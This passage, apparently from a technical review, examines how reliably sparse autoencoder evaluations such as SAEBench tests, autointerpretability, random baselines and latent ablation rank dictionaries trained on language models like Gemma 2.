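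That is much better evidence than a measure tuned and tested on the same families would have given. Still, the correlation is with the threshold the theory predicts, not with any independent measurement of absorption. In steering tests on layer 6, pushing along a family's shared direction and pushing along a member's direction each raised the network's preference for the family's name by a median of 0.0523 logits. Random directions had almost no effect. The family and member directions therefore affect the network's output, but the difference between parent and child that the new measure detects in the decoder made no difference to that output.

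### How the outcomes can come apart

Steering cost, agreement between ablations, and absorption are separate properties of a latent, as the mammal example shows. In one SAE, the mammal latent does not fire on pigs, and it has encoder row p − q and decoder column p. In another SAE, the mammal latent is correct, and its encoder row and decoder column are both p. Steering uses only the decoder column, so both latents have exactly the same steering cost.

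Suppose a tenth of the mammals in the data are pigs, and the later layers respond linearly. Ablating one latent has the same effect as ablating the other on every mammal except pigs, so the output error is 0.10 and the pair easily passes Li's test. It would still pass if pigs made up as much as a quarter of mammals. The two-cosine rule would narrowly reject the pair, because the cosine between the encoder rows is 0.707 and the cutoff is 0.71. A score could therefore perfectly predict both steering cost and the result of the ablation test without showing that one of these latents never fires on a pig.

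## Whether cheap scores rank whole dictionaries, and whether the benchmarks can be trusted

A score that finds the right latents inside every dictionary can still pick the wrong dictionary.

Suppose three latents in dictionary A have scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and ablating them moves the network's output by 4, 5 and 6 units. Three latents in dictionary B have scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and ablating them moves the output by 1, 2 and 3 units. The correlation between score and effect is 1 within each dictionary, but B has the higher average score (1.0 against 0.8) and the smaller average effect (2 against 5).

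This can happen whenever training shifts the score of every latent at once. Encoder biases and the sparsity penalty move the ideal alignment score away from 1, and aligned training fixes the score at 1 for both good and bad latents. Neighbour density depends on the dictionary's width. For random directions in 2,304 dimensions, it rises from about 0.063 with 16,384 latents to 0.072 with 65,536, even though the latents are no better.

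Comparing whole dictionaries also shrinks the sample, because a dictionary of 65,536 latents provides thousands of data points for a comparison within it but only one for a comparison between dictionaries. With ten dictionaries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

### Ninety dictionaries

The largest comparison of this kind uses autointerpretability. That isn't a cheap score, because it needs a judge model, but the comparison shows how correlations across dictionaries behave. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, 30 for each of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs covered five designs and six values of L0, from about 50 to 820. For each SAE, they compared the average autointerpretability score of 1,000 latents with the average AxBench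 steering score of 100 of those latents.

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across all 90 SAEs, τ between interpretability and usefulness for steering was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also the better one for steering about 65% of the time.

That average combines groups with very different values of τ. It was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 and −0.22 at 520, and it was 0.42 for JumpReLU SAEs and −0.20 for Gated ones. The groups contain only 15 or 18 SAEs, so chance could produce values up to about 0.35 in either direction. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar L0, the average fell to 0.165, with a confidence interval that included zero. Interpretability and steering both change with L0, which may be part of the reason they agree overall. A score that takes little compute could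 agree with a benchmark for the same reason. Karvonen and colleagues found that many SAEBench scores correlate strongly with sparsity, and they advise comparing designs over a range of L0 values.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents that steer well by amplifying each latent and keeping those that caused a large change in the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the steering score from 0.133 to 0.328. After selection, τ between interpretability and steering was −0.069. They take this as evidence that interpretability is irrelevant among the latents that steer best, and may even be harmful.

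The second figure doesn't support that conclusion, because the −0.069 compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, while the 0.298 compares it with the steering score itself. If selection raises one SAE from 0.10 to 0.25 and another from 0.20 to 0.40, the second is better both before and after, but the first has the larger gain (150% against 100%). More interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher steering scores, which makes a large percentage gain harder. The interpretability score was also averaged over the whole SAE, not just the selected latents. We therefore don't know whether interpretability predicts steering after selection.

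### How noise limits a correlation

A weak correlation can also mean that the benchmark is noisy. A test's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between the SAEs in a comparison, with noise supplying the rest. If the noise in the score and the noise in the test are independent, then

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the test)

Suppose the true quality of a set of SAEs has a variance of 1 and a test adds noise with a variance of 1, so the test's reliability is 0.5. A perfect score, equal to the true quality, would have a covariance of 1 with the test. The standard deviations are 1 and √2, so the correlation would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. No score could do better on average, but a researcher who didn't know about the noise would conclude that the perfect score misses half of the variation in quality.

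A test's reliability also depends on which SAEs it compares. If the test has a noise standard deviation of 0.008 and the SAEs' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, its reliability is 0.975 and the limit is 0.99. If the true standard deviation is only 0.008, the reliability falls to 0.5 and the limit to 0.71. A low-compute score may therefore agree well with a benchmark on a mixed collection of SAEs and poorly on a set of similar ones, even though the score itself is no worse.

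### Running the same test five times

Chanin audited six of the SAEBench tests against five requirements. A test's score should rise with an SAE's true quality, wherever that can be computed, and should rise during training. It should change little when the test is rerun with a new random seed, and scores for different SAEs should differ by more than the test's random variation. Finally, settings that are supposed to be interchangeable should produce the same ranking.

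The six tests were sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, autointerpretability, and sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on one public SAE with 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The number after SCR or TPP is how many latents the test ablates.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
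|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column, 3.93 times the unrounded standard deviation, is how much two SAEs must differ, with one run each, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. For TPP with 10 latents, this threshold is larger than the score. Nelson and colleagues reported a drop from 0.38 to 0.33 on SCR for SAEs with negative firing strengths. If the noise is similar on their model, that drop would exceed the threshold for 10 latents but not the one for 500.

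RAVEL's average score barely changes from run to run, but only because its two parts shift in opposite directions. The parts, changing the intended attribute and preserving the others, have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, so either one alone is much noisier than the average.

A test can also score dictionaries reliably even if its scores for single latents are noisy. With 14 passages and 84% accuracy, chance alone gives one latent's autointerpretability score a standard deviation of about 0.10. Averaging over 1,000 latents reduces this to about 0.003, close to what Chanin measured. Correlations across single latents, such as the 0.32 between alignment and autointerpretability, don't benefit from that averaging.

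### Checking the tests against known features

A test with low noise can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be present only if its parent is, and siblings never occur together. Some features are far more common than others, as in language.

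Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, covering five designs and seven values of L0 from 15 to 45. Each had 4,096 latents, enough for only the most common quarter of the features. Because the true features are known, one can compute two measures of quality:

- Direction match pairs each decoder column with a different true feature and averages the absolute cosines of the pairs.
- Firing match pairs each latent with the feature it correlates with best, and computes how accurately the latent fires when that feature is present (an F1 score).

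Only three kinds of test could be checked this way. Autointerpretability needs real text for a judge to describe, and RAVEL needs a real language model to edit. The Spearman correlations over the 35 SAEs were:

| Test | With direction match | With firing match |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature, k = 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, one feature, k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, mixed concepts, k = 16 | +0.82 | +0.46 |
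| SCR, 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |

Each mixed concept uses "and" or "or" to combine a feature the SAE has room for with one it doesn't. Chanin included them because a human concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to several features in the network.

Sparse probing does best, but it stops distinguishing good SAEs from better ones. With k = 16, almost every SAE identified single features with more than 99% accuracy, while direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

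SCR with 10 latents looks respectable by comparison, and the case against it is weaker there than at higher settings. The strongest evidence against it is that a perfect dictionary, with the true directions as decoder columns and the correct firing strengths, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin also found that the correlation between SCR and direction match ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across synthetic datasets with different statistics. But each of those correlations comes from only five SAEs, so chance alone could produce a difference that large.

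TPP is harder to defend. With 10 latents, its score was unrelated to direction match for features the SAEs had room to learn, but had a correlation of +0.42 with direction match for features they had no room to learn.

Firing match and direction match also rank SAEs differently. In four of the five designs, firing match fell steadily as L0 rose, while direction match stayed level or improved. So even when the ground truth is fully known, anyone proposing a low-compute score would have to say whether it is meant to predict good directions or correct firing.

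### Scores that fall as training continues

For the next check, Chanin trained two BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and ran the tests at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, sparse probing, sae-probes, autointerpretability and RAVEL all improved with training. TPP improved with 10 or fewer latents ablated but got worse in all four SAEs with 50 or more. With 500 ablated, it fell by 0.03 to 0.06 per billion tokens.

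SCR also fell in all four SAEs at 50 latents and above, and in both BatchTopK SAEs at 10. At 20 latents, the setting Karvonen and colleagues emphasise, SCR fell by about 0.07 per billion tokens in the two BatchTopK SAEs.

Chanin infers that these tests would rate an untrained SAE above a trained one. This goes too far, since the slopes leave out the first 100 million tokens, and an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both tests when they ablated 10 latents. The argument also assumes that more training makes an SAE better, which is debatable because training rewards absorption. Concepts may also spread over more latents as training goes on. But SCR's negative correlation with the known features at 50 latents and above doesn't depend on that assumption, and it also suggests that SCR favors worse SAEs.

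These four SAEs were very different. A harder and more realistic case is a set of four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionaries the training sampled at each step. Chanin trained each with three seeds, for 300 million tokens. Only seven of 34 scores varied clearly more between variants than noise would explain. Four were basic statistics (squared reconstruction error, explained variance, the cosine between activation and reconstruction, and the share of live latents). The other three were RAVEL and sae-probes with k = 1 and k = 5.

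The share of live latents, which is computed by counting firings, was the most repeatable score. The choice of variant accounted for 78% of its variance, compared with 25% to 27% for the two sae-probes scores, and it ranked the four variants in the same order with every seed. Scores that take little compute can therefore rank dictionaries consistently, but the ranking may still be wrong. The four basic statistics all ranked the variant with the fewest nested dictionaries first, as expected, because nesting makes reconstruction harder. Sae-probes with k = 5 consistently ranked a different variant first.

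The tests gave similar rankings only when the SAEs were very different from each other. The average correlation between the tests' rankings was 0.44 for the first set of four and 0.08 for the Matryoshka set.

Chanin recommends reporting sae-probes, ordinary sparse probing, autointerpretability and the combined RAVEL score, and avoiding SCR, TPP and RAVEL's two component scores. Sae-probes performs best. There is less evidence for recommending RAVEL and autointerpretability, because nobody could compare those two metrics with known features.

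### Tests that don't use the decoder

A test can pass the audit and still fail to validate some scores computed without retraining or ablation. Chanin took a public SAE with 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder columns, so each latent fired as before but wrote another latent's direction. A third SAE had random weights and a threshold that gave it the same L0.

| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
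|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three tests depend only on when latents fire, so a useless decoder doesn't affect their results. Shuffling the decoder's columns would change most alignment scores from near 1 to near 0 but leave these results unchanged. The shuffle wouldn't change c_dec either, because the set of columns stays the same. Chanin rejects two of the tests that do use the decoder, so RAVEL is the only recommended test that could directly confirm what a decoder score is taken to show.

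This is less of a problem for ordinary SAEs, whose decoders have not been shuffled. On the synthetic data, sparse probing tracked direction match fairly well, even though sparse probing uses only the encoder and direction match uses only the decoder. SAEs with good encoders evidently tend to have good decoders too. The agreement between c_dec and sparse probing is therefore still indirect evidence.

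The random SAE had an autointerpretability score of 0.694, close to the 0.71 that a judge would get by always answering "no". The trained SAE scored only about 0.10 higher than the random one.

SAEBench's absorption test has nearly the opposite problem, because it relies on decoder directions instead of the original measure's ablation step. Karvonen and colleagues wanted the test to work at every layer and to catch cases that manual inspection showed the original had missed, so their version also counts partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents. These reasons are sensible, but the test is no longer a causal evaluation. If a score based on decoder geometry correlates with it, part of the agreement could arise because both use the same decoder columns. Chanin didn't audit the absorption test, so its noise is also unknown.

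### Random baselines

Shuffling damages an SAE after training. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead prevented parts of it from learning in the first place. They compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped kinds:

- The frozen decoder keeps random columns throughout, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move its columns, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
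- The frozen encoder keeps random rows, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. The results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds, were:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
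| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on autointerpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. With the frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on a version of the test where guessing would give 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every test. The frozen decoder comes closest on sparse probing and the soft-frozen one on RAVEL. Across all models, layers and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each SAE had only three seeds, so non-significant differences in the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines and trained SAEs perform equally well.

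RAVEL scores also need to be compared with 0.5. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 for changing the intended attribute and 1 for preserving the others, which averages to 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely above that. On layer 19, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51, so their near-tie with the baselines mainly shows that the test didn't work on that layer.

The soft-frozen result is the most striking, but "random" is a misleading description of it. A column that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the column can learn a great deal about a feature without breaking the constraint. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the constraint makes it practically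 impossible for a column to point exactly at a given feature, but it still allows a cosine of 0.6.

They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the cosine with a new direction can be at most about 0.31. At that limit, the sparse probing score dropped only from 0.659 to 0.637, and the RAVEL score from 0.728 to 0.681. So decoders that have learned little can still score well on these tests, and the broader criticism holds even if the baselines are less random than their names suggest.

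Given Chanin's shuffling result, the frozen-decoder autoencoder's success on sparse probing is unsurprising. The test uses only the encoder, which was still trained.

A low-compute score that agreed perfectly with sparse probing would place the frozen decoder only 0.03 below the trained SAE, so agreement with this test can't show that a score recognises a learned decoder. The problem is worse for c_dec because an evenly random decoder has almost the lowest value possible. c_dec would probably rank such an SAE above the trained one, and this error would barely reduce its agreement with sparse probing. A better validation would add frozen SAEs to the collection and require the score to rank them last. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design, but they don't compute alignment scores or c_dec for their own baselines.

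One low-compute score, explained variance, does pass this check. It was significantly higher for the trained SAE in all 30 comparisons, a better record than either compute-intensive test had. But it did not distinguish between four designs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on synthetic data with 3,200 features of very unequal frequency in 100 dimensions. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, yet TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. The missing features were mostly the rare ones, which contribute little to the reconstruction error.

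### Which token the ablation uses

Validating a low-compute score by ablating single latents requires no classifier, judge model or labelled concept, but the experimenter has to choose where to ablate each latent, because it fires on many tokens. The usual choice is the token on which it fires most strongly. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this choice depends on the SAE being tested, so two SAEs may be tested on different tokens.

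Noël matched similar latents across six public SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Depending on the pair of SAEs, the matched latents fired most strongly on the same token in only 30% to 48% of cases. Among near-identical latents, the figure was 60% for the pair of SAEs that agreed most.

Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and six more on Gemma 3 1B. The SAEs in each group started from the same initial weights, so a latent with a given number began as the same latent in all six. They differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate or the number of active latents. Noël ablated each latent at up to six tokens and measured how much the network's next-token probabilities changed.

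When each SAE used its own top tokens, differences between SAEs on particular latents accounted for 7.6% of the variance in the results on Gemma 2 and 11.9% on Gemma 3. When all six used the same tokens, those shares fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. Another way of choosing the shared tokens gave 6.3% on Gemma 3, so the correction there is less complete than the 2.4% suggests. More text made the problem worse because, with more tokens to choose from, the SAEs' top tokens matched less often. On Gemma 2, agreement on the top token fell from 18% to 10% as the sample grew sixteenfold.

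Fixing the tokens raised the reliability of the latents' measured effects from 0.74 to 0.87 on Gemma 2 and from 0.63 to 0.77 on Gemma 3. By the earlier formula, this raises the highest correlation a perfect score could reach from 0.86 to 0.93 on Gemma 2 and from 0.80 to 0.88 on Gemma 3.

Differences between tokens for the same latent in the same SAE made up 67% of the variance. Agreeing on one token would make two SAEs comparable, but we would still know little about what a latent does on other tokens. Li's method adds up the effect over all patches and 500 images, which avoids both problems but takes more computation per latent.

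The SAEs in Noël's paper were trained on only 12 million tokens, and the comparison covers only the 93 latents on Gemma 2 and 53 on Gemma 3 that fired on a common token in all six SAEs. The paper also measures disagreement about individual latents. Averaging over thousands of latents might cancel much of that disagreement, so the results don't prove that ablation ranks whole dictionaries wrongly.

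However, a group average can also depend on whether each latent's ablation effect is divided by the size of the edit, which is larger for latents that fire strongly. Noël compared the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary's latents with latents of similar frequency in a random dictionary. Without the division, the trained latents had about 0.68 times the effect of the random ones. With it, they had 1.69 times the effect, and both differences were statistically significant. The undivided figure measures what the network loses when the latent disappears, and the divided one measures how sensitive the network is to the latent's direction. A score computed from decoder columns of length one contains no information about how strongly a latent fires, so it would probably predict only the divided figure.
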